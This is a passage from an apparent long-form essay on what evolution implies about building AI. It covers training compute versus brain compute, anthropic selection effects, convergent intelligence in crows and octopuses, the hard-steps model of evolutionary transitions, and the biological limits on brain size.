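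Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence, a more favorable view than calling them a wrong turn.

### What the answer changes about cost

If training resembles a lifetime, the computation it needs should be compared with what one brain performs while growing up. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 32, which is 17 orders of magnitude below Cotra's estimate for evolution. (Her estimate based on a human lifetime was higher, at 10^28 FLOP, because she allowed for machines learning less efficiently than brains.) OpenAI used about 20 times as much computation as that brain to train GPT-4, which was not human-level AI.

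Byrnes's explanation is that a lifetime of learning is enough only for a learner with a good design. Evolution took a billion years to produce that design, and engineers have to produce their own. He expects them to do it by ordinary research, so they can infer little from evolution's slowness about how long they will need. He also suggests that one cause of delay was that early humans had no reason to share ideas if nobody was listening, or to listen if nobody was sharing, a problem AI developers don't face.

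Buckman's match makes evolution's computation look more relevant. But a model trained on human writing inherits the results of both human evolution and the culture that Pope credits for the rise in human abilities, without repeating either. In Karpathy's view, this inheritance is the main reason pretraining works at all.

Language models inherit human abilities unevenly, because people write down proofs and programs but rarely how they keep their balance. Zador quotes Moravec's description of reasoning as "the thinnest veneer of human thought", supported by a billion years of evolved perception and movement. In 2019 Zador therefore proposed that AI researchers aim first for the intelligence of a mouse, and he thought human intelligence might be only a small step further. Language models have since overtaken most people at mathematics, although no one first built an AI with the intelligence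 of a mouse. That order would be surprising if AI had to retrace evolution's path, but it makes sense if models get their abilities from human writing.

### When a loose analogy is still useful

An imperfect comparison can be worth making when no better one is available. Rothschild defends a comparison in the opposite direction, using AI to understand the human mind. He grants that AI systems train on vastly more data than people encounter and use methods with no known counterpart in the brain. But nobody has a well-developed theory of how people learn, and machines that learn language or chess face recognisably similar problems, so he treats them as a provisional model of human learning. He then asks which features the two would have to share for a conclusion about one to apply to the other.

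Arguments from evolution differ in how closely AI training must resemble natural selection for them to hold. Moravec's conclusion that machines could be intelligent requires very little resemblance, since it relies only on brains being physical things that arose without a designer. Using evolution to set an upper limit on the resources needed to build such machines assumes that engineers can search at least as well as evolution did. Predictions about sudden jumps or unintended aims require a much closer resemblance because they depend on how each process changes a mind, which is where Byrnes and Karpathy find the largest differences.

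The analogy's value also depends on what else researchers can study. For pretraining, they can examine the many models already trained, which are a much closer case than any animal. They have far less evidence about the kind of system Sutton wants, which would keep changing its own weights for years as it works. Only animals have kept learning for that long, so how they learn over a lifetime is still among the best evidence available about such a system.

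## Whether human intelligence was a lucky accident

If evolution produced human intelligence by a fluke, its success is weak evidence about AI, however closely AI training resembles evolution. The argument that engineers can probably build human-level AI depends on this success not having been a fluke, and so does the estimate of the most computation they could need. People can't rule out a fluke from their own existence alone.

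Shulman and Bostrom compare two extreme possibilities. In one, small improvements lead all the way from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the other, no such path exists, and intelligence evolves on only one living planet in 10^1000. Every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced it, however rare civilisations are. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because nobody observes the planets where intelligence never appeared.

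Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts intelligence with sonar. Both evolved on Earth, but this doesn't show that they are about equally hard to produce. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it, whereas they could never find themselves on a planet without intelligence, however hard it is to evolve.

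The same bias affects the ceiling on computation. Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP covers the nervous systems of one planet. If intelligence evolves on one such planet in a thousand, an engineer who copied evolution should expect to need about a thousand planets' worth of computation, or 10^44 FLOP, which is a small change for such a loose ceiling. If it evolves on one in 10^1000, the figure would be 10^1041 FLOP, and the original ceiling would be useless.

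### Ten rooms or a thousand

Philosophers disagree about how to reason when your own existence is part of the evidence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some group, called the reference class. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also a reason to favour theories on which many observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom show the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a separate room, with the rooms numbered from 1. The people know the setup but can't see or talk to each other, and each tries to work out how the coin landed.

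Someone who uses self-sampling first considers heads and tails equally likely, because everyone is in the same position either way. Suppose they then discover that their room is one of the first ten. Everyone would discover this after heads, but only 1 per cent would after tails. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, with a probability of 100/101.

Someone who uses self-indication multiplies the ordinary probability of each outcome by the number of people it would put in their position. Heads gives half of 10, or 5, and tails gives half of 1,000, or 500, so before they know their room number they consider tails 100 times as likely as heads. If they then learn that they are in one of the first ten rooms, the two outcomes become equally likely, because either one would put ten people in those rooms.

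| Assumption | Chance of heads, room unknown | Chance of heads, room among the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 50% | 99% |
| Self-indication | 1% | 50% |

The self-sampling answer depends on the reference class. If the class contains only people who know they are in the first ten rooms, learning the room number changes nothing. The choice of class makes no difference under self-indication, because a larger class has more members but a proportionally smaller share of them are in one's position.

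### From rooms to planets

We can apply self-sampling to evolution by using all evolved intelligent beings as the reference class. Every one of them lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether such planets are common or rare, so our own existence gives us no reason to think that intelligence evolves easily.

The exception is odds as long as one in 10^1000, at which intelligence would almost certainly never appear anywhere unless the universe contained an unimaginable number of living planets. In a smaller universe, the existence of any observers would be strong evidence against odds that long. But some cosmologists' theories describe an infinite universe, where even events this rare would happen somewhere.

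Self-indication gives a very different answer. Someone who starts out thinking the easy and hard possibilities are equally likely should come to think the easy one is 10^1000 times as likely, because it would put that many more observers in our position. Ordinary evidence is too weak to overturn odds like these. According to Shulman and Bostrom, even if biologists found evidence that made the hard possibility a trillion trillion times as likely as the easy one, a believer in self-indication should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so hard to evolve.

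Self-indication favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, but other evidence limits how easy we should think it is. Human intelligence appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, few civilisations would arise on a planet as old as ours. We also see no sign of aliens, who might have settled the Earth before people evolved if they were common and able to travel between stars. A believer in self-indication should therefore expect intelligence to evolve slowly but fairly reliably, and should explain the absence of aliens by some later obstacle, such as the difficulty of interstellar travel.

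Shulman and Bostrom also consider the possibility that advanced civilisations might simulate huge numbers of people with experiences like ours. The number of such people would then depend mostly on how much of the universe's resources those civilisations used for computing. Intelligence could evolve some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system without reducing that number much. So even under self-indication, the evolution of intelligence could have required some luck, though nothing close to a one in 10^1000 chance.

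Shulman illustrates the appeal of self-indication with a radio show that tosses a coin, then phones one random number after heads or 100 after tails. Anyone who gets a call should strongly suspect tails. He also mentions collective betting. If everybody in the numbered rooms bet a dollar on tails at even odds, they would together win 1,000 dollars after tails and lose only 10 after heads. But the radio show is an imperfect comparison, because the people it doesn't call still exist, while the people in the rooms would not exist if they had not been created.

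Self-indication settles a question in biology using almost no biology, which is suspicious. It also has the odd consequence that someone who gives even a tiny probability to the existence of infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. A reader of Shulman and Bostrom's paper replied that the real lesson is to be careful with infinity. Those who accept self-indication can treat the worry about luck as answered, but everyone else needs evidence that could not have come from the selection effect.

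### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence and everything it requires evolved at least once among our ancestors, not that any of it evolved twice or that other animals have abilities our ancestors lacked.

In an example from Shulman and Bostrom, we start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets with observers like us. Finding it on Earth then makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. Clever animals outside the human line provide the same kind of evidence about parts of intelligence. Biologists call the independent evolution of similar traits convergent evolution.

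The earlier an animal's lineage split from ours, the more of our evolutionary history we can test for luck by studying it. The last ancestor we shared with octopuses, which Moravec described as having a primitive net of nerves, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles do, and they can remember, communicate visually and use tools. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), their cognitive structures resemble ours only in being made of neurons.

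Crows offer a test of whether intelligence can evolve separately in distant lineages, because birds and people last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without being trained to, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, pass on ways of using them, and deceive other crows to protect hidden food. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün told Quanta that a bird with a 10-gram brain can do roughly what a chimpanzee does with a 400-gram brain.

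The elephant's line split from ours much later, about 100 million years ago, and our last common ancestor was already a mammal. Elephants use tools, have a sense of number, show empathy and can pass the mirror test, in which an animal has to recognise its own reflection. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that considers elephants comparable to the non-human great apes.

Before people knew that other lineages had evolved complex learning and tool use, it was reasonable to suspect that one of these abilities was the great barrier to human-level intelligence. Luck could explain why our ancestors overcame such a barrier. But if other lineages overcome it on only one planet in a million, it would be a remarkable coincidence for several to have done so on Earth.

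### How birds and mammals built similar circuits

Crows are weaker evidence against a lucky accident if their last common ancestor with humans already had the crucial brain circuits, because both lineages could then owe their intelligence to the same accident.

Mammals reason with the help of the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of neurons. Birds have no such sheet, and anatomists long assumed that birds acted mostly on reflex. In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the circuits in bird brains and found that a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge was wired much like the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the wiring from a common ancestor. A few decades later Luis Puelles compared embryos, found that the two structures grow from different places, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

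Three teams published new evidence in the journal *Science* in February 2025. One team, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, studied chicks, mice and geckos (*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*). All three animals process sensory information through a similar circuit. Some neurons receive signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, others combine the signals, and others send the results to the rest of the brain.

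The team injected embryos at different ages with a chemical that marks newly formed cells, then checked where the marked cells ended up. In mice, the neurons that send results out form first and those that combine signals form last. In the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, the neurons that receive signals form first. Geckos have one circuit that develops in roughly the mouse's order and another in the chick's, although the gecko finding comes from only eight embryos.

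Rueda-Alaña and her colleagues also measured which genes were active in about 3,100 chick neurons and 3,600 mouse neurons. They pooled equal numbers from each species and had software group the cells by gene activity. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, were similar in the two species, but excitatory neurons, which stimulate other neurons, differed much more. In four of the six excitatory groups, but in none of the inhibitory groups, more than 85 per cent of the cells came from a single species. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), team member Marco Grillo compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which do the same job but develop very differently.

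Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared catalogues of brain cells from chickens, mice and reptiles. They also found that the animals shared most types of inhibitory neuron, while many excitatory types had diverged. But excitatory neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, had stayed similar, and some neurons elsewhere in the chicken brain resembled those in the deep layers of the neocortex. In her dissertation, *Development and Evolution of Pallial Cell Types and Structures in Amniotes* (2025), Zaremba describes the result as a mosaic of old and new cell types.

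The third team, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), studied the DNA switches that control which genes a cell uses. In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, they trained deep learning models to recognise the pattern of switches in each type of cell. The patterns for inhibitory neurons were very similar in birds and mammals, while those for excitatory neurons matched to varying degrees. VIB's *A new view on 300 million years of brain evolution* (2025) includes an image of a stretch of chicken DNA switching on a gene in mouse neurons, as the models had predicted. Birds and mammals evidently still use some of the same genetic controls.

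Separate origins seem the most likely explanation for the circuits, but this isn't settled. Rueda-Alaña and her colleagues assume that animals that inherit a circuit also inherit the way it develops, and acknowledge that their methods can't definitively rule out a common origin. Other specialists disagree about what the results mean. Maria Tosches told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while Güntürkün thought the findings fitted Karten's ideas better.

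The teams also studied chickens rather than crows, and Rueda-Alaña's team focused on circuits that process the senses, not on reasoning. Still, if evolution reached a similar circuit at least twice by different routes, the circuit probably didn't take extraordinary luck. Tosches suspects that vertebrates have only a limited number of ways to build an intelligent brain. That would make it easier for evolution to find a workable design once vertebrates existed, but it wouldn't show how hard it was for vertebrates to evolve in the first place.

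### Where luck could still be hidden

All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom say nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, so they could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. The common ancestor might also have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lines of animals, but they all use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that the animals' common ancestor already had.

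AI developers would have a problem if real neurons did something essential to intelligence that simplified models leave out. This seems less likely because today's AI systems do difficult mathematics with artificial units far simpler than real neurons. Other luck shared by all animals on Earth matters much less to developers. The Earth's geology or its place in the Solar System may have been unusually favourable to the evolution of intelligence, but developers don't need to recreate those conditions to build AI.

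The intelligence of animals such as crows may also work in a way that evolution could never extend to human level. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to a chess program, which can beat any person at chess but can't easily be adapted to other tasks. If crow intelligence is similarly limited, the fact that it evolved is only weak evidence about how hard it is to evolve ours.

No other living species has reached human level, possibly because humans prevented it rather than because the last stretch of evolution was lucky. People have caused mass extinctions and taken over the role of dominant tool-user. Shulman and Bostrom count all the other human species among those we drove extinct. If the first species to reach human level usually prevents others from following, most civilisations will have no rivals even where intelligence evolves easily.

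*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a blog post, argues that luck was involved. Its author suspects that general intelligence is hard to design because it would be a single tool for solving every problem, and mathematics often seems to rule out tools that good. The author guesses that the difficulty of finding the best program grows exponentially with the program's length. If each extra bit doubled the work, a program 100 bits longer would take about 10^30 times as much work to find.

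The post divides human intelligence into an easy part that natural selection could improve gradually and a hard part that appeared by luck in a chimpanzee-like ancestor. In this account, selection then quickly adapted the easy part to work with the hard part. If this is right, engineers can't design the hard part from scratch and will have to copy it from the brain.

One reader objected that a problem can get exponentially harder as it grows and still be manageable at the size that matters. The author agreed that this might make human-level AI feasible. Another reader pointed out that chimpanzees already have self-awareness and solve problems, so the lucky step may have come earlier. The timing of evolutionary transitions is another way to test such ideas.

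Language models are some evidence against the post's prediction. They learned from the writing of people who already had the hard part, but developers still gave them considerable mathematical ability without working out how the brain does mathematics.

### How much the animals narrow the possibilities

A calculation with invented numbers gives a sense of how much the animal evidence is worth to someone who doesn't accept self-indication. Suppose they think there is a 40 per cent chance that human intelligence took no extraordinary luck. They divide the other 60 per cent equally among four places where one lucky step could have happened:

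- before nervous systems existed
- in the design of the first nervous systems
- between those nervous systems and brains like a crow's
- between brains like a crow's and human brains

If octopuses, crows and elephants rule out luck in the step from the first nervous systems to crow-like brains, the 15 per cent assigned to that possibility is shared among the others in proportion to their probabilities. The chance that no extraordinary luck was involved then rises from 40 to 47 per cent.

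The argument about AI benefits slightly more. Luck before nervous systems existed, such as in the origin of life, creates no difficulty for engineers who already have computers. Including the possibility that the luck came that early raises the chance that evolution's luck conceals no special obstacle to AI from 55 to about 65 per cent. Someone who doubts that a crow's intelligence resembles an early stage of ours should raise that chance by less.

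The ceiling on computation also depends on when the luck occurred. Cotra's count begins with the first neurons, so earlier luck doesn't change it for engineers who can start with working artificial neurons. But if luck shaped the design of the first nervous systems, or the path from animal to human intelligence, engineers might have to repeat the search many times, and the evidence from octopuses, crows and elephants doesn't limit how many.

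## Whether the search or the planet set evolution's pace

If evolution needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, that luck should have affected when its main events happened. Life began roughly four billion years ago, but people appeared only about 300,000 years ago. If evolution took that long because intelligence is very hard to find, the Earth was probably lucky to produce it at all, and engineers may have a long search ahead. But the Earth may also have been unfit for large, active animals for most of that time. In that case, conditions on the planet would explain much of the delay, and we could infer very little from it about how hard intelligence is to find.

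### Steps that usually fail

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that evolution's search was hard. He had noticed that humans appeared when the Earth was nearly 5 billion years old, while the Sun's whole lifetime is about 10 billion years. There is no obvious reason for these two periods to be so similar, since nuclear reactions in the Sun have nothing to do with mutations in animals.

Carter asked how long intelligence usually takes to evolve on a planet like ours. If it usually took far less than the Sun's lifetime, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it took about as long, that would be an unexplained coincidence. But if it usually takes far longer, most planets never produce observers, and the few that do probably produce them fairly late. Carter thought this last explanation was the most likely.

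Carter proposed that our evolution included one or more hard steps, transitions so unlikely that each would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) illustrates this with a die. Two sixes in a row are likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

If a planet stays habitable for a time *T*, the chance of completing one hard step is small and roughly proportional to *T*. If *n* hard steps have to happen, the chance of completing them all grows as *T*^*n*. With five steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 2^5, or 32, times as likely to produce intelligence.

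On the rare planets where every step succeeds, the steps fall like *n* points placed at random on a line of length *T*. They divide the line into *n* + 1 pieces, including the one after the last step, and each piece has an average length of *T*/(*n* + 1). This average doesn't depend on how hard each step is. A step that normally takes 100 billion years has the same average wait as one that normally takes 100 trillion, because observers exist only where both happened in time.

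For example, if a planet is habitable for 5.5 billion years and intelligence takes five hard steps, the average gap between steps is 5.5/6, or about 0.92 billion years. Intelligence arrives on average after 4.6 billion years, with 0.92 billion left. This is close to Earth's history if Earth can support plants and animals for about another billion years.

The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in 1998 that the earlier steps should be evenly spaced too, and the usual candidates roughly are. Mills, Macalady and colleagues surveyed the published lists in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) and picked out the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells with nuclei, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest.

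That match is weaker evidence than it looks. The gaps should be equal only on average. In the five-step example, a single gap has a standard deviation of nearly 0.8 billion years, so a much less regular history would also have fit the model. Researchers have also used even spacing to help decide which transitions count as hard steps.

### How long the Earth has left

If intelligence takes *n* hard steps, it arrives after *n* average gaps, with one more gap remaining, so *n* is roughly the time taken divided by the time left. Carter first assumed that about 5 billion years remained, which suggested one or two steps. Later climate models reduced the remaining time to about 1 billion years, because as the Sun brightens, the weathering of rocks should remove carbon dioxide from the air until plants starve. Carter then raised his estimate to five or six steps. Hanson and his colleagues use a range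 of about 3 to 9 in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021).

Newer climate research suggests fewer steps. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) argues that weathering depends less on temperature than earlier models assumed. Land plants could then survive for up to another 1.86 billion years, until heat rather than a lack of carbon dioxide killed them. If water first flowed on the Earth 4.4 billion years ago, that upper limit lowers the estimated number of steps from 4.4 to 2.4. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) uses a three-dimensional climate model to estimate that plants have between 1.35 and 1.87 billion years left, which implies between 2.4 and 3.3 steps.

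One planet's history can't settle how many hard steps evolution took to produce intelligence. If the Earth stays habitable for 6.3 billion years in all, a chain of five hard steps that finishes in that time would still finish within the first 4.4 billion years about 17 per cent of the time. Having fewer steps wouldn't necessarily make intelligence common either, because even a single step can be arbitrarily unlikely.

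### Putting odds on the steps

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues instead chose a list of transitions and estimated how hard each one was. Their longest list had four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence.

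They treated the average wait for each transition as unknown, giving equal probability to every order of magnitude from a few minutes, about as fast as bacteria can divide, to 10^19 years. They then updated these probabilities using dates from the fossil record. In one version, they assumed that the Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and stays habitable for 5.2 billion years, and that life appeared 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells 1.8 billion years ago and sex 1.2 billion years ago.

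Nobody can observe a planet where one of these transitions failed, so in their update Snyder-Beattie and colleagues divided the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all four transitions happen in time.

| Chance that a planet like ours completes all four transitions | Probability before using the dates | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Better than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
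| Better than 1 in 10^12 | 39% | 1.4% |
| Better than 1 in 10^24 | 71% | 11% |

The dates are strong evidence against short average waits, since a transition that usually takes 100 million years is unlikely to take a billion. But they can't distinguish a long average wait from a far longer one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the probability they give to extremely poor odds therefore depends on the range of waits they started with. To put even 10 per cent of the probability on odds better than 1 in 100, they would have had to cap each average wait at about 63 billion years.

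They consider such a cap too strict, because a transition may need many features to arise together by chance. If it needs 100 yes-or-no features, the odds of getting them all are 1 in 2^100, or about 1 in 10^30. That reasoning is weaker for anything natural selection could build in useful stages, as it built the eye. Researchers disagree about whether language evolved in stages or appeared suddenly.

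In *A Lonely Universe* (2022), a review in the journal *Inference*, the astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver compares our position to that of a crow 40 minutes into a 50-minute session of puzzles. The time the crow takes on each puzzle suggests how hard that puzzle is. Lineweaver objects that life elsewhere need not face the same puzzles. Using timings from Earth to judge the odds elsewhere, he argues, is like using the date of the Great Vowel Shift, a change in English pronunciation, to predict when it will happen on other planets. AI developers are also taking a different route, so the odds against evolution's route are a poor guide to theirs.

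### A planet that was not ready

In a paper published in *Science Advances* in February 2025, Mills and colleagues suggest that there may have been no hard steps. Carter had dismissed the idea that intelligence usually evolves quickly, because he could not see what would have delayed it on Earth. Mills and colleagues point to environmental changes, especially the slow rise of oxygen, as an explanation for the delay.

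The air held almost no oxygen for roughly the first half of the Earth's history. Oxygen rose above trace levels between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago and settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's level. The Earth has therefore been reliably fit for people for only about the last 9 per cent of its history. Open fires need about 88 per cent of today's level, so industry based on burning fuel could not have started much earlier either.

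Complex cells probably needed only 0.001 to 0.4 per cent of today's oxygen level, but even that may not have been available until oxygen first rose. The case is less clear for animals, which may have needed 0.1 to 1 per cent. Geologists disagree about whether oxygen reached that level shortly before animals appeared or hundreds of millions of years earlier.

A transition that seems to have happened only once need not have been improbable, because extinction may have removed the other cases. Biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired photosynthetic bacteria directly only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done so separately, 90 to 140 million years ago. They know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, and if these had died out long ago, nobody would know about this second case. The first success can also prevent others, as when photosynthesis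 filled the air with oxygen and destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

However, suitable conditions make a transition possible without making it likely. The air was breathable for people for about 400 million years before any appeared. Dividing those 400 million years by the 1.35 to 1.87 billion years left gives an estimate of only 0.2 to 0.3 hard steps since then, which fits best with none. A single hard step would still happen that early about a fifth of the time, and two would do so 3 to 5 per cent of the time.

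Carter had answered an earlier version of the oxygen argument by pointing out that living things produced the oxygen, so its late rise may itself have resulted from a hard step. Mills and his co-authors argue that once photosynthesis existed, the rise of oxygen may have been only a matter of time. The disagreement is then largely about how hard photosynthesis was to evolve.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested the effect of oxygen. They assumed that land vertebrates were impossible until oxygen rose 800 million years ago, and that intelligence was impossible until land vertebrates appeared 340 million years ago. These assumptions made shorter waits more likely, but over 60 per cent of the probability still went to odds worse than 1 in 10^12. The 60 per cent figure also depends heavily on the starting range.

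Mills and colleagues propose ways to test their alternative to the hard-steps model, which they do not claim to have refuted. Biologists could look for signs that the supposedly unique transitions happened more than once. Geologists could work out what conditions each transition needed and when the Earth first met them. Astronomers could examine the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars. If the origin of life is a hard step, few of those planets will show any sign of life. If life starts easily but oxygen-producing photosynthesis is hard, many will have life but few will have much oxygen. If there are no hard steps, oxygen should be common on the older planets.

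Earth's evidence on the origin of life is suggestive but disputed. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, puts the odds at about 13 to 1 in favor of life starting quickly in Earth-like conditions, based on a date of 4.2 billion years ago for the last common ancestor of all living things. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, conclude that life could still be very rare despite its early start on Earth.

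### The delays that matter for AI

Hard steps before the first nervous systems matter little to AI developers, who already have computers. If the origin of life, photosynthesis, complex cells and multicellular animals were all hard steps, intelligent life could be extremely rare and AI could still be fairly easy to build. A lack of oxygen could also have held back large animals for a billion years without making a mind any harder to design.

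The relevant period began with the first nervous systems, 550 to 600 million years ago. This period is shorter than the average gap between hard steps in the five-step example, so it probably contains no more than one or two of them. The human and chimpanzee lines split only about 7.4 million years ago, and in the same example a hard step would come that quickly only about 0.7 per cent of the time. Ege Erdil, who calculated the energy-based ceiling on evolution's computation, suggests that the change from ape to human was too quick to be a hard step. This counts against the idea that general intelligence appeared by extraordinary luck in a chimpanzee-like ancestor.

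Yet every list in the survey by Mills and his co-authors treats *Homo sapiens* as a hard step. The model concerns the wait before a step, not the time the step takes. A player may throw a die many times before getting two sixes in a row, but the two sixes take only two throws. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on when the wait began. If only an ape could have taken the step, the wait began roughly 25 million years ago, and the probability of so short a wait for a hard step is about 2 per cent. If animals much less like humans could have taken it, the wait may have begun as early as 300 million years ago, when the lines leading to birds and mammals split. The probability is then 24 per cent, which makes the timing only weak evidence against a hard step.

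Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, discuss the no-hard-steps account but argue that two transitions were intrinsically difficult: the genetic code and symbolic language. A code and its interpreter are useless without each other, so they have to develop together. The paper supports this argument with a game-theoretic analysis and presents it as a conjecture. If it is right about language, AI developers get ready-made in human writing something that was hard for evolution to produce.

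The change from apes to people could be difficult to engineer even if it involved no hard step in Carter's sense. A transition that usually takes 500 million years on a planet full of animals does not count as a hard step.

### Erdil's correction for luck

If evolution was lucky, engineers who reran it might have to simulate many planets before one succeeded. Erdil noticed that, under the hard-steps model, simulating one planet for longer would take less computation. With five hard steps, running it ten times as long raises the chance of success by a factor of 10^5, as much as simulating 100,000 planets would.

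To estimate how much longer the run would have to be, Erdil used Hanson's work on civilisations that expand through space, which suggests that they start about a billion light years apart. A cube of space that wide contains about 10^20 planets, so Erdil took the odds of one starting on any given planet to be about 1 in 10^20. Because the chance grows as *T*^*n*, raising it to roughly even odds requires multiplying the time by about 10^(20/*n*). Accounting for luck therefore adds about 20/*n* orders of magnitude to the computation.

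| Hard steps | Orders of magnitude added | Ceiling, starting from 10^45 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10^47 |
| 5 | 4 | 10^49 |
| 2 | 10 | 10^55 |
| 1 | 20 | 10^65 |

Erdil used about ten steps, which made the correction small. The newer climate models imply two or three steps, which would add 7 to 10 orders of magnitude. The correction grows when there are fewer steps because each step has to be harder for the overall odds to stay the same.

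The odds are the least certain part of the calculation. If they were 1 in 10^1000, five steps would add 200 orders of magnitude, and Erdil doubts that the odds have a lower limit in an infinite universe. The formula also assumes that the steps are about equally hard. If one step accounts for nearly all the improbability, the search takes about as long as that step, and the correction approaches 20 orders of magnitude however many other steps there are.

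However, the formula includes steps that engineers can skip. If only one of five equally hard steps came after the first neurons, repeating it would still add about four orders of magnitude. If none did, the estimate for an engineer starting with working artificial neurons would need no correction for hard steps.

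## Whether the limits on brains also limit machines

Human brains prove that human-level intelligence is possible, but evolution has never produced superhuman intelligence. The case for superhuman AI depends partly on what limited brains. If the limits were food, childbirth and slow nerves, engineers may be able to build machines much more intelligent than humans. But machines could meet the same limit if extra intelligence is of little use, or if every intelligent system gets harder to improve as it gets smarter.

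### What held brains back

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or a little over 400 kilocalories a day. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) says it makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. The brain, heart, gut, kidneys and liver together account for 70 per cent of the energy a resting body uses. A larger brain therefore meant finding more food or using less energy elsewhere in the body. A Santa Fe Institute overview of the physics of computing describes the brain's energy use as a massive burden on reproductive fitness. It mentions cooking, which releases more calories from meat and tubers, as a leading explanation of how our ancestors got enough energy to support it.

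Machines don't have to run on the energy a body can spare. A data centre supplied with one gigawatt has as much power as 50 million brains use, though its owner still has to pay for the electricity and get rid of the heat. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* says that by 2027 a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Energy therefore limits the number of machines the world can run much more than the size of any one machine.

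Childbirth also limited brain size. A baby's head has to fit through a birth canal that can't widen much without making it harder to walk upright. The brain can do more of its growing after birth, but it already takes about 60 per cent of a newborn's energy. A longer childhood also increased the risk that our ancestors would die before having children.

A birth canal doesn't limit the size of a neural network, but training is something like a childhood, since it takes months and costs a great deal for a leading model. The developer only has to train the model once and can then run as many copies as there are chips for, whereas people have to teach each child to read separately.

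The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, and many fibres inside the brain are much slower. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 million metres per second. In the 1.5 milliseconds a fast nerve signal would take to cross 15 centimetres of brain, light could travel through 300 kilometres of cable. Signal delays would therefore slow a much larger brain, but a machine can fill a building without that problem.

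It doesn't follow that machines think millions of times faster than people. A standard language model serving a single user has to read all its weights from memory to write each token. The Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes. A chip that reads 8 trillion bytes per second, about the best available in 2025, needs 17.5 milliseconds to read them all, which limits it to 57 tokens per second, many times faster than speech but nowhere near a million times faster. Developers can speed up a model by splitting it across several chips, but moving data still constrains machines. The IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

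Natural selection also had to produce animals that could fight infection, find mates and survive hungry seasons. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that our ancestors needed to notice predators at the edge of their attention, which may have left us too easily distracted for long stretches of abstract work. Hunter-gatherers seem to have had little need to count beyond five or ten, whereas developers can train a model directly on mathematics. Developers also want models to be cheap and fast, so a company may sell a less capable model than it could build, but that commercial decision doesn't limit what is possible.

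### The evolutionary optimality challenge

A sceptic can use these drawbacks to argue that people are already about as intelligent as natural selection would favour. Selection had hundreds of thousands of generations to act on brains, so greater intelligence should have spread if its benefits had outweighed its drawbacks. The fossil record gives this some support, because the second period of growth that Gingerich found in human brain size ended about 10,000 years ago.

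Bostrom and Sandberg turned this kind of argument into a test for proposals to enhance people with drugs, genetic changes or other methods. In what they call the "evolutionary optimality challenge", they ask of any supposed improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They take the challenge seriously because evolution has built systems, including the brain, that are far beyond anything engineers have designed. But they think a proposal can meet it in three ways.

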